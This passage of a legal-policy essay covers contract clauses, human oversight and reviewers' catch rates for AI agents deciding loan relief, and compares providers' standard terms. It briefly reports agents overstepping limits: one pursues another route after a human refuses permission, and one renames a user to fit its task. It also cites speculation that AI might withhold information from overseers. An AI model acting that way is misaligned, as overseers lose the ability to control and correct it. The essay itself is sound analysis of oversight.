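National law still has to recognise the rights. Clause 17 requires the parties to choose the law of a country that allows them. This caused a problem in Ireland, which still follows privity, the rule that generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, as Arthur Cox's *New SCCs with Wider Application Introduced by European Commission* explained. A&L Goodbody's *Irish Government Plugs Gap in Protection under SCCs* describes the government's quick response. Since June 2021, Ireland's *Data Protection Act 2018* has let people enforce transfer clauses made for their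 benefit, and it treats their claim as one founded on contract. Other regions' model clauses don't go as far. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Not So Standard Clauses* (2023) describes Latin American protections as strong but dependent on national law, while in South-East Asia's version the parties choose which law applies.

### Do people use these rights?

The clauses are common, but how often anyone enforces them is much less clear. noyb (2020), an Austrian group that litigates privacy cases, called them mostly "secret law". During a case against Facebook, it received only the text that the Commission had already published, not the agreement the companies had signed. Obtaining the signed agreements regularly took months or a lawsuit. noyb had also seen companies' terms that allowed individual claims but not class actions.

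These complaints come from one campaigning group's cases and concern the clauses used before 2021. The current version lets a non-profit organisation represent people, which should help. noyb had also urged the Commission to require publication, but people still receive a copy only if they ask for one.

In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay a German citizen, Thomas Bindl, €400 because data about him had gone to the United States through a Commission website. Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Week* called the ruling the first of its kind. The Commission had no standard clauses in place for that transfer, so Bindl was not enforcing them. Such a small award suggests why few people would bring a case like this alone.

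### The clauses for buying AI

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers. The supplier promises to look for bias in its data, to let humans override or stop the system, and to keep logs. These promises would be valuable to someone denied a benefit by the system, but no clause lets that person enforce them.

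| | Data transfer clauses | AI procurement clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Can affected people enforce them? | Yes, with listed exceptions | No clause gives them this right |
| What do they provide on automated decisions? | One module restricts them and requires human review | An optional article makes the supplier help the public body explain them |
| Who receives compensation? | The person harmed, as well as the other company | The buyer or the supplier, through indemnities for certain outside claims |
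| Can the parties change them? | No, if they want to rely on them for the transfer | Yes |

Only the optional article provides anything specifically for affected people, and even there the supplier owes its duty to the public body. That body can audit the supplier once a year and publish the conclusions, so it can enforce the promises if it chooses to. It may also owe affected people duties under public law, so the lack of a contractual duty to them matters most when they want to sue the supplier.

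Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that the clauses are not binding. Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. A buyer could add third-party rights itself, using Clause 3 of the transfer clauses as a model.

### What companies cannot agree away

The lender and the provider can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but they cannot reduce the borrower's statutory rights. If both breach the GDPR in handling her data and this harms her, she can claim compensation from either, regardless of any cap they agreed. The law also limits what her own contract with the lender can exclude. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, the lender cannot enforce a term excluding its liability for discrimination.

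EU consumer law also prevents unfair standard terms from binding consumers. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A term requiring the borrower to accept as correct every figure the agent uses would probably be unfair. The rule covers her contract with the lender, not the supply contract, so she could not use it to change what the provider promised.

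Outsourcing does not transfer a deployer's regulatory duties either. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks that buy technology services remain fully responsible for meeting their obligations under financial services law. However, a regulator usually enforces such duties, and the borrower may be able to complain about a breach but not sue for it.

### Claims that need no contract

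If a figure is inaccurate, statutes on personal data may offer the most direct claim against the verification company. In Europe, the GDPR provides a right to compensation. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act often covers companies that sell income reports for credit decisions. It requires them to follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible, and it lets consumers sue.

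Negligence is harder to establish, because courts are reluctant to find a duty of care where the only loss is financial. In *Goonewardene*, the payroll company owed the employee no duty of care over her wages, according to Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Holds That Employee Cannot Bring Wage Claims*. The claim may be easier to make in England, where the highest court held in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994) that an employer owed a former employee a duty of care when writing a reference. The borrower could argue that the verification company's report was similar to a reference, although the company never employed her.

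If a duty exists, the agent's unpredictability may not be a good defence. Blycha and colleagues argue that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. A company that knows agents sometimes exceed their instructions can therefore foresee that kind of harm.

Discrimination law covers decisions that are unfair to a protected group. Suppose the agent refuses loans to 30% of women and 18% of men because it treats part-time work as a sign of risk. In Britain, a woman it refused for that reason could claim indirect discrimination, and the lender would have to show that the rule was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. To make her case, she would need the refusal rates, which only the lender has.

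Product liability suits physical harm better. The EU's new directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Blycha and colleagues note that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A patient injured by faulty software could use these rules without proving negligence, and the developer could not exclude its liability by contract. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not compensate the borrower for late fees.

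### Would third-party rights expose firms to unlimited claims?

Companies can reasonably object to third-party rights because a supplier may know how much one customer could lose but not how many outsiders might sue. SHRM's *ADP Isn't Liable for Employer's Alleged Wage Violations* reports that the court in *Goonewardene* worried about "considerable litigation defense costs", which the payroll company would pass on to employers.

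In the earlier example, wrongly refused borrowers lost $1.8 million, 60 times the $30,000 a year that the lender pays the verification company. If such a failure had a 2% chance of happening each year, it would cost an average of $36,000 a year, more than the company's entire fee. No sensible supplier would accept that risk without raising its price.

At 500 income checks a day, or about 180,000 a year, the $36,000 cost comes to 20 cents a check. Legal costs and an insurer's margin would add to this, and the 2% is an assumption. Still, a lender could plausibly pay that much to protect its borrowers.

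The contract can reduce the risk further by naming one group of beneficiaries, letting them enforce only a few promises, and capping what each can recover. The UK Act also guards against double payment. If the lender has already recovered a borrower's loss from the provider, a court must take that into account when it decides what the provider owes the borrower.

Insurance is a less certain answer, because standard American liability forms have let insurers exclude generative AI since January 2026. A supplier should therefore check its policy before accepting these claims. Blycha and colleagues similarly warn that strict liability will discourage the use of agents if companies have no practical way to manage and insure the exposure. The objection is convincing against a clause that lets "anyone affected" enforce the whole contract, but much less convincing against a narrow clause.

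### A clause for the borrower

The supply contract could contain this sentence:

> Any borrower whose request for payment relief the agent refuses may enforce the provider's promise that the agent will not refuse relief on the basis of payroll data more than 30 days old. The borrower may recover up to $5,000 of the resulting loss, and the provider may not raise against the borrower any defence it has against the lender. No later change to this contract affects a request already made.

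The table tests it under English law.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent uses two-month-old data and the borrower loses $1,200 | She can recover $1,200 from the provider |
| The same mistake costs her $9,000 | She can recover $5,000 and must seek the rest elsewhere |
| The data is a week old but the agent misjudges her hardship | She has no claim under this clause |
| Her brother, who guaranteed the loan, loses money because of the refusal | He has no claim, because the agent did not refuse a request of his |
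| The lender has not paid the provider's bill | She can still recover, because the clause removes that defence |
| The companies delete the 30-day rule after she applies | She keeps her right |
| The provider becomes insolvent | She may recover little unless insurance covers the claim |

California courts would probably let borrowers enforce the clause too. It expressly states that borrowers may sue, which is strong evidence of what the parties expected. To meet the motivating-purpose condition, the parties could add that they adopted the 30-day rule to protect borrowers.

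The provider might reply that the verification company misdated the data. That would not defeat the claim, because the provider promised a result rather than reasonable care. The provider would have to pay the borrower and then seek compensation from the verification company.

The borrower must first learn that the clause exists, and noyb's experience suggests that a right to request a copy is not enough, so the lender's refusal letter should quote the clause. If the letter also gives the source and date of each figure, as the earlier information clause requires, the borrower can see whether the provider broke its promise.

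## Which powers must humans keep over the agent, and do they use them well?

A right to sue the provider helps the borrower only after the agent has wrongly refused her. A control clause is meant to prevent the refusal, or to reverse it before she misses a payment. The table lists seven powers the lender might want over its agent, each with a sample clause and a common way it can fail.

| Power | Sample clause | How it fails |
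|---|---|---|
| Limits on action and value | The agent may not defer more than $10,000 per loan in any 12 months | Permitted steps combine into a forbidden result |
| Approval beforehand | The agent may not start default proceedings until the credit manager approves | She approves without reading |
| Escalation | The agent must refer any request that depends on payroll data more than 30 days old | The agent does not recognise the case, or other software filters out the referral |
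| Suspension | The credit manager may stop the agent at any time, without the provider's help | Nobody notices the fault, or no staff can take over the work |
| Reversal | The lender will withdraw a wrong refusal, refund fees and correct the borrower's credit record | The harm has spread beyond the lender's systems |
| Withdrawal of authority | The lender may end the agent's mandate on one day's notice | The lender can no longer do the work without the agent |
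| Approval of changes | No new tool, data source or model goes live until the credit manager approves it | The provider retires the old version |

Limits on single actions miss combinations, such as two $6,000 deferrals on the same loan, so the sample clause adds up all deferrals made within 12 months. The limit also has to cover sequences of actions, because it can matter who takes which steps. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of an institution that allows a user to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both in the same workflow.

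An approval clause should state what happens if nobody answers, and the safe default is that the agent waits. It should also state what a refusal covers, because agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on with a different approach. If the credit manager refuses to let the agent buy payroll records from one company, the clause should also stop it from buying them elsewhere. The clause should also name a channel for approvals, because Blycha and colleagues warn that the legal effect of an approval given over Slack, a workplace chat service, is uncertain.

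Escalation depends on someone or something recognising that a case is unusual. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which an agent sends its request for help to an orchestrator, the software that coordinates the other agents, and the orchestrator decides whether a human sees it. This spares people trivial questions but could hide an important one. An agent also cannot escalate a problem it has not noticed, and the lender's agent saw nothing doubtful in the borrower's payroll figure. A trigger that ordinary software can check, such as the date of the figure, is safer than an instruction to escalate when unsure.

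The power to suspend an agent is useful only if someone is watching. Suppose the agent decides 800 requests a day around the clock and develops a fault at 8 p.m. on a Friday. If nobody checks it until 8 a.m. on Monday, it will have decided 2,000 requests with that fault. The lender could set the agent to stop automatically if its refusal rate doubles. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

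New tools and models need their own approval because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, risks often appear when an agent gains new abilities or enters a new setting. Under the information clause, the lender gets 30 days' notice of a new model, which gives it time to test the model but no right to reject it. A control clause would add that right and require the provider to keep the old version running for, say, 90 days.

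### Who decides when the contract is silent?

No list of clauses will cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the economist's ideal of a contract that specifies what should happen in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short because nobody can think of every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Parties also leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. The paper finds similar gaps in the goals that developers give AI systems.

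Suppose a factory closes and 3,000 of the lender's borrowers lose their jobs in the same week. The mandate covers individual hardship but not mass redundancies, so someone has to decide whether the usual rules still make sense. A residual control right is the right to decide what a contract leaves open. The lender could assign it in one sentence: "The credit manager decides any case that this mandate does not cover, and the agent takes no adverse action until she has decided."

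Such gaps are more likely when several agents work together. The IBM paper *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that complex behaviour can emerge from interactions among fairly simple agents, people and their surroundings, so studying each model alone underestimates the risks. It also cites a simulated workplace in which an agent could not find a particular user and renamed another user to match, which few drafters would have thought to prohibit. The paper is not about contracts, but it gives drafters a good reason to specify who decides unforeseen cases instead of only adding prohibitions.

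### Formal and real authority

The person with the right to decide may not be the one who actually decides. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's (1997) distinction between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative.

The credit manager may have formal authority to overturn any refusal. But if she sees only the agent's summary, "income stable at $4,200 a month", she will probably agree with it. The agent then has most of the real authority, because it chose which facts she sees. She needs information that the agent did not write, such as the dated payroll record and the borrower's own letter.

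In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has less reason to investigate if the boss has both the right and the information to overrule them, so a boss might get better work by staying uninformed. Drawing on this model, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that future AI systems able to act strategically might have a similar incentive to withhold information from their overseers, but they call this speculative. This argument would be a poor reason to keep the credit manager uninformed today, since she would be unable to catch a wrong figure.

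The provider also has some real authority. In what Park calls "stacked delegation", the lender delegates judgement to a model whose developer has already set its limits through training. The lender can change the agent's instructions but not those limits. Park tested 20 two-option business choices on versions of an open model from before and after alignment training, which steers a model towards values its developer has chosen. The alignment-trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to.

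In Park's mathematical model, a system that chooses one option 90% of the time must shift by about 0.51, on a standard measure of statistical distance, to reach an even split. A system that chooses it 99% of the time must shift by about 1.61, roughly three times as far. Before signing the contract, a lender that plans to be more generous in a recession should therefore test whether the agent will follow a more generous policy.

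### The delegation envelope

Asking a human about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Armesto and Kolb define a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without asking. If A is the set of actions available to it, the envelope D is:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

An action *a* is inside the envelope only if it fits the task (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and is within the agent's institutional authority (ι). In their example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, the new fare costs at most 200 more and the airline data is less than 15 minutes old. A fare that costs 230 more is outside the envelope, and so is any international trip.

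Software often cannot be certain that a condition holds, so Armesto and Kolb add a version based on probability. The agent may act alone only if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises.

Suppose the lender requires 90% confidence for a payment reminder and 98% for a refusal of relief. For a particular borrower, the agent's software estimates a 99% probability that it has understood the request, 97% that the evidence is acceptable, 98% that the method is right and 100% that it has authority. If these are independent, the probability that all four conditions hold is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 1, or about 94%, so the agent may send a reminder but must ask before it refuses relief.

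The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. If the software incorrectly treats payroll data as always current, it could assign 99% confidence to evidence that is two months old. Armesto and Kolb present the envelope as a framework and have not tested it in a working system.

*LoMASA* (2026) describes an assistant that prepares sales quotes for businesses, and illustrates how people and an agent might divide decisions. In a test of 1,512 decisions, fixed rules sent 42.5% to a manager, the system settled 38.0% automatically, and the rest went to a salesperson. About 89% of the automatic decisions were correct, no better than a simple rule did on the same cases. An agent can therefore still make many wrong decisions within well-defined limits on what it may decide alone.

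### Acts that no agent may perform

The law could set some of the limits on what an agent may do. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes a European list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could cover sales of core assets, structural changes to a company, and commitments above a standard value, such as €1 million in some sectors. German commercial law already places similar limits on people. Even a general commercial agent has no authority to sell the principal's whole business or its land.

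For other transactions, they propose an "authority traffic light". A business would choose a standard grade of authority for its agent and display it as a colour for humans and as a digital certificate for other software. Internal limits would not bind outsiders who neither knew nor should have known of them. They suggest that Air Canada's chatbot could have shown that it could sell ordinary tickets but not grant discounts. Its promise of a discount would then have had no effect.

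The lender might use green for deferrals up to $10,000, amber for larger ones that a human must confirm, and red for default proceedings. A borrower who saw an amber light could not rely on the agent's unconfirmed promise of a $12,000 deferral. The colours make the limits clearer but shift risk to borrowers who overlook or misunderstand them.

A list of reserved decisions based on transaction value also does little for the people affected. A lender that refuses to defer $6,000 commits to nothing, so the refusal would never reach a €1 million threshold, but the borrower could lose her home. For consequential decisions, the parties should write their own list based on the effect on the person. It might require a human to make any decision to repossess a home, end a benefit or dismiss an employee.

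An agent's authority can also grow in stages. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) compares this to taking on a new employee, whose scope widens as performance and trust develop. Zhu and Cai also require evidence that the organisation can detect failures and recover safely. Before raising the agent's limit to $15,000, the lender could hold a drill in which staff stop the agent and reverse 50 test decisions within an hour.

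### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". It does not generally require a human to approve each decision.

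Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

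Hacker and Holweg doubt that a human can monitor an agent in real time when it makes many decisions at once. They want the rules to set minimum intervals between reviews, define what each review covers and require a written record of the result. They also note that a deployer that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use can legally become its provider. A lender in that position would have to meet Article 14 itself and might lack the technical information to do so, because the Act's duty to cooperate does not extend to the company that built the underlying model. The supply contract should therefore require the supplier to provide that information.

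### One reviewer and 300 loan proposals

A reviewer can have every power in Article 14 and still lack the time to use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical loan company whose agent drafts reminders, suggests new repayment terms and proposes freezing accounts or sending them to collection. A human reviews about 300 proposals a day. Over a 7.5-hour day without breaks, that leaves about 90 seconds for each.

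A reviewer may be able to check a reminder in ninety seconds, but can hardly read a repayment history and a letter about an illness in that time. If a proper review took 15 minutes, 300 proposals a day would take 75 hours, the work of ten reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when human approval is a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the level set in the company's policy. A lender with one reviewer for all 300 proposals should not describe its process as human decision-making.

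More time per case would not solve every problem. In the same example, the agent guesses borrowers' sex from their names. Darapaneni and colleagues planted this fault in an artificial log of 6,000 accounts. At the same level of risk, the agent proposed adverse action about six percentage points more often for borrowers it took to be women. If half of a day's 300 proposals concerned such borrowers, the bias would add about nine adverse proposals. Each could look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer would need statistics for the whole group to notice the bias.

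*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends that a loan officer make each final decision and be able to pause the system if it shows systematic bias. The power to pause is of little use to an officer who sees only individual files.

### Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. To measure how well people notice harmful requests, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

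Testers rejected only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An AI classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so combining both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its product needs fewer interruptions. The testers were working in a practice environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is strong evidence against relying on long series of approval requests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

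People did better in a randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 34 participants reviewed an agent's actions one at a time. Each participant saw seven actions that went beyond the agent's task. They approved 96 of these 238 actions (40.3%) and stopped about 60%. This differs so much from Anthropic's result that neither figure should be used as a general rate for human reviewers. The length of the session, the kind of action and how obvious the danger is probably all affect the rate.

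*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) suggests that people approve more of AI agents' code as they gain experience reviewing it. Repeat reviewers' approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 points for another agent, Devin, but hardly changed for two others. The increases may only reflect improvements in the agents' code. Reviewers who worked with several agents showed similar increases for each, which a change in the reviewers would explain better, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

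Experts making judgements in their own field may be less easily led. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, so automation bias affected about 7% of all assessments. The rate must be higher among assessments where the AI was wrong, since the 560 include cases where it was right. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more frequent.

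These experts had formed their own view before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's proposal usually hasn't formed a view beforehand. None of these experiments tested loan officers reviewing an agent's refusals, so the lender would have to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

### Fewer but better approvals

One remedy is to ask people less often and about more important matters. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but the figures suggest that they give plans real thought.

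The request also has to show what approving it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a routine-looking setup script does not show what the script will do. At the lender, a button marked "approve outcome 4B" would be similarly uninformative.

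*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens and found that most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the evidence. Adding a summary of the likely consequences seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further and sped up decisions, although the size of this effect is uncertain. The paper warns that people may trust a confident but wrong summary, so each statement should link to its evidence. It also warns against judging a screen only by how many unsafe actions people reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

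A good screen for the lender might read: "Refusing will leave $6,000 due on Friday. The income figure is from payroll data 61 days old. The borrower reports reduced hours." Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. This takes longer, so it works only if reviewers handle fewer cases.

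### Sampling and planted errors

Suppose the 300 daily proposals include 24 account freezes or referrals to collection, and the reviewer spends 15 minutes on each. That takes six hours. The remaining hour and a half is enough to review six randomly chosen proposals from the other 276, or 120 in a month of 20 working days.

If 5% of the routine proposals are wrong, the chance that a month's sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. At an error rate of 1% the chance is about 70%, and at 0.1% it is only 11%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, the 70% falls to about 45%. Sampling therefore reveals common faults but is poor at preventing rare disasters, and it does not protect a borrower whose case is not in the sample.

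AI developers already rely on very small samples to monitor their own agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Human oversight therefore depends almost entirely on how well the automatic monitors select records, and people may never see a fault that the monitors miss. A contract that allows automatic selection should also require people to review a random sample of the agent's activity.

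The lender can test whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting known bad outputs into the queue and counting how many they catch, as Reid and colleagues recommend. If the lender planted six false proposals a day for ten days and the reviewer caught 30 of the 60, the catch rate would be 50%. The software must block these proposals from taking effect even if the reviewer approves them. Reid and colleagues also want a maximum workload for each reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The supply contract could require software that enforces this maximum.

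### Automatic limits and reversible actions

Automatic limits are not subject to reviewer fatigue. In Anthropic's test, the classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The classifier can also have "hard denies", which are rules against actions it should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The lender could enforce its 30-day limit on payroll data in the same way, which would have kept the borrower from being refused even if no reviewer noticed the date.

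How well limits work depends a lot on who writes them. In an early analysis of the experiment on permission policies, 16 participants wrote rules for the agent in advance. Their rules, combined with later approvals, blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. The group was small, and the plausible range was about 10 to 40 points, but the lender still should not expect a busy manager to write good rules unaided. It should first test the rules on past cases, including some where granting relief was the right answer.

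Automatic limits also cannot settle questions of judgement, so if one blocks a refusal, the case still needs a human.

Making actions reversible limits the harm from everyone's mistakes, including the reviewer's. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent holds a fare before anyone buys the ticket. A three-day wait before each refusal, with late fees suspended, would work similarly for the lender and give staff time to check the most serious cases.

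Keeping refusals reversible also costs the lender money. If it suspends a $35 late fee on 1,600 proposed refusals a month, it could forgo up to $56,000 a month. It could reduce this loss by charging the fee later if the refusal proves correct, though a borrower already in difficulty would then owe more. The lender also can't control what happens after it reports a missed payment to a credit agency, because other companies may act on the report before a correction reaches them. The agent should therefore have no power to send such a report until the waiting period has ended and a human has checked the refusal.

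## What do present contracts for AI agents say?

The lender could ask for every clause suggested so far, but many customers accept the provider's standard terms without negotiating when they open an account. Under these terms, the customer is usually responsible for what the agent does, and the provider promises little about logs, faults or losses.

### Fourteen documents for nine coding tools

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares the terms of nine coding assistants and agents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The study started from a survey of 90 such systems and kept those with public terms, which gave 14 documents. Two researchers independently read the versions available on 12 February 2026 and sorted the clauses into four groups, discussing unclear ones until they agreed: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data,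 and delegation. For example, they put OpenAI's statement that users "own the Output" under ownership, and its requirement that users check the output for accuracy under responsibility.

Users generally get the rights to the code an agent writes and are responsible for whether it is correct and legal. GitHub requires users to ensure that suggestions from its Copilot assistant do not break the law or infringe anyone's rights, and Replit accepts "no responsibility or liability" for accuracy. Treude concludes that the terms treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, however much the agent did by itself. This is close to the view that an agent is only a tool.

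Indemnities differ more between providers. Replit's users must cover any loss that Replit suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor's users must cover claims about unauthorised use, breaches of the law or of other people's rights, and content they submit. OpenAI itself indemnifies business customers against claims about output, but they lose this protection if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety, filtering or citation features. The indemnity also excludes beta services, so early users of a new feature may have no protection.

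The documents are not fully comparable. For Amazon's tool, the study used only a 2023 service-level agreement. For Anthropic, it used the consumer terms and the usage policy, although businesses sign different terms. The researchers analysed only the wording, so they could not tell how often providers enforce their indemnities or whether courts would uphold them. Many developers may not know about these duties, since the products rarely mention them.

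### Anthropic's terms on five points

Companies that build on Anthropic's models accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. The table compares both documents, as they stood in November 2026, with examples from other standard terms.

| Point | Anthropic's terms for businesses | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for actions | The customer, for all activity under its account | Anthropic's consumers answer for all "Actions"; GitHub's users answer for Copilot's suggestions |
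| Disclosure of AI use | The customer must tell anyone who receives high-risk advice or is the subject of a high-risk decision | OpenAI's users may not present output as human work |
| Human review | A qualified person must review high-risk recommendations before the customer acts on them | OpenAI's users must check output, with human review "as appropriate" |
| Access to logs | No clause in the main terms | None among the clauses that Treude quotes |
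| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | For Anthropic's consumers, the greater of the amount paid and $100 |

The first row resembles the imputation clause based on credentials and has the same problem with theft. The customer must promptly tell Anthropic if someone has compromised its account, but the terms do not state that this notice ends the customer's responsibility for what the thief does.

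Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" to include what the model does in other software on the user's behalf. An archived version of the terms also makes users responsible for having every permission those actions need. If an agent shops on a website that bans agents, the user may therefore have breached Anthropic's terms as well as the website's. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, describes users' liability for such actions as an emerging area of law.

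### A stricter rule than the AI Act's

Anthropic's policy requires human review of decisions to approve or deny a loan, set its amount, rate or limit, or reduce or close an existing loan. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the AI's output and the authority to change it, and remains responsible for the decision. This rule is stricter than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not generally require a person to approve each decision.

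If the lender's agent ran on Anthropic's model, it would not be allowed to reject new loan applications without human review. It is less clear whether the rule would also cover the borrower's request, because the list does not mention payment relief. If the rule did cover it, reviewing 800 decisions a day for 15 minutes each would take about 27 people working 7.5 hours each.

In an earlier update, Anthropic limited the rule to consumer-facing output and excluded dealings between businesses, but the current policy applies to anyone who uses its products to make such recommendations. Anthropic can change its business terms on 30 days' notice, so a customer that relies on a particular reading should keep checking that it still holds.

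Anthropic monitors for violations and can warn a customer or slow, suspend or end its access. This monitoring would probably not show whether a reviewer at the lender spent fifteen minutes or five seconds on a file, because the review happens in the lender's own systems. Anthropic may ask for information about compliance, but the customer supplies it. Suspension is a serious penalty, and Anthropic accepts no liability for resulting losses. A lender with 800 requests a day would need staff ready to take over if its access were suspended.

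The borrower would also struggle to enforce the rule herself. According to the policy, the high-risk requirements "are meant to protect individuals". If Californian law governed the contract, as it does for customers outside Europe, she could cite that sentence as evidence that protecting people like her was a motivating purpose of the contract. She would still have to show that letting her sue fitted the parties' expectations, which is harder. For customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the contract is governed by Irish law, which still generally follows privity.

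### Who pays under the standard terms

Anthropic's liability cap depends on past fees, so it is lowest when the agent is new. Suppose the lender builds its own agent on Anthropic's model and pays $10,000 a month. Anthropic's liability is at most $20,000 if the agent fails after two months, and $120,000 if it fails after a year.

The terms also exclude some losses completely, including lost profits and lost data. Clifford Chance point out that these are among the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, for instance when a coding agent deletes a database or a sales agent sets the wrong price.

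Neither the cap nor these exclusions apply to indemnities. Anthropic indemnifies business customers against claims that their paid use of the service, or its output, infringes intellectual property. Customers indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to their use of the service that breaches the usage policy.

If the lender's agent denied loans without the required review and the rejected applicants sued Anthropic, the lender could owe the full amount of any judgment. The lender's indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the law or the contract. If a fault in the model caused the wrong denials, Anthropic would owe the lender at most a year's fees.

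One can reasonably defend part of this arrangement, because Anthropic cannot see whether the lender reviews its decisions and the lender can easily make sure that it does. A low cap on losses from the model itself is much harder to justify, because the lender cannot inspect or retrain the model. Anthropic might reply that it sells the same model for thousands of purposes and cannot price the risk of each one.

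### What law firms tell customers to ask for

Clifford Chance wrote its article for companies that buy agents. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) also takes the customer's side, although it sets out the supplier's likely objections. It covers contracts with integrators, firms that build agents into a company's existing systems. Bristows' advice on acts beyond an agent's intended scope was for customers too. These articles therefore describe what a well-advised customer would want, and a supplier's lawyers would dispute much of it. Law firms also earn fees from renegotiating contracts.

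Mayer Brown start from the principle that the party with control should bear the responsibility. If the lender insists on a particular model against its integrator's advice, the lender should bear more of the risk. If the integrator chooses the model and designs the workflow, it should take responsibility for the result. They concede that this principle is often hard to apply because one failure can have several causes, as the borrower's refusal did.

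They also recommend access to the agent's logs, decision traces, tool use, prompts and instructions, model version, and evaluation results. The contract should settle how long the supplier keeps these records and in what format it delivers them. The right of access should continue for a period after the contract ends. Otherwise, a lender that changed providers in June might be unable to explain why it refused a loan in May.

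### From a software licence to a service

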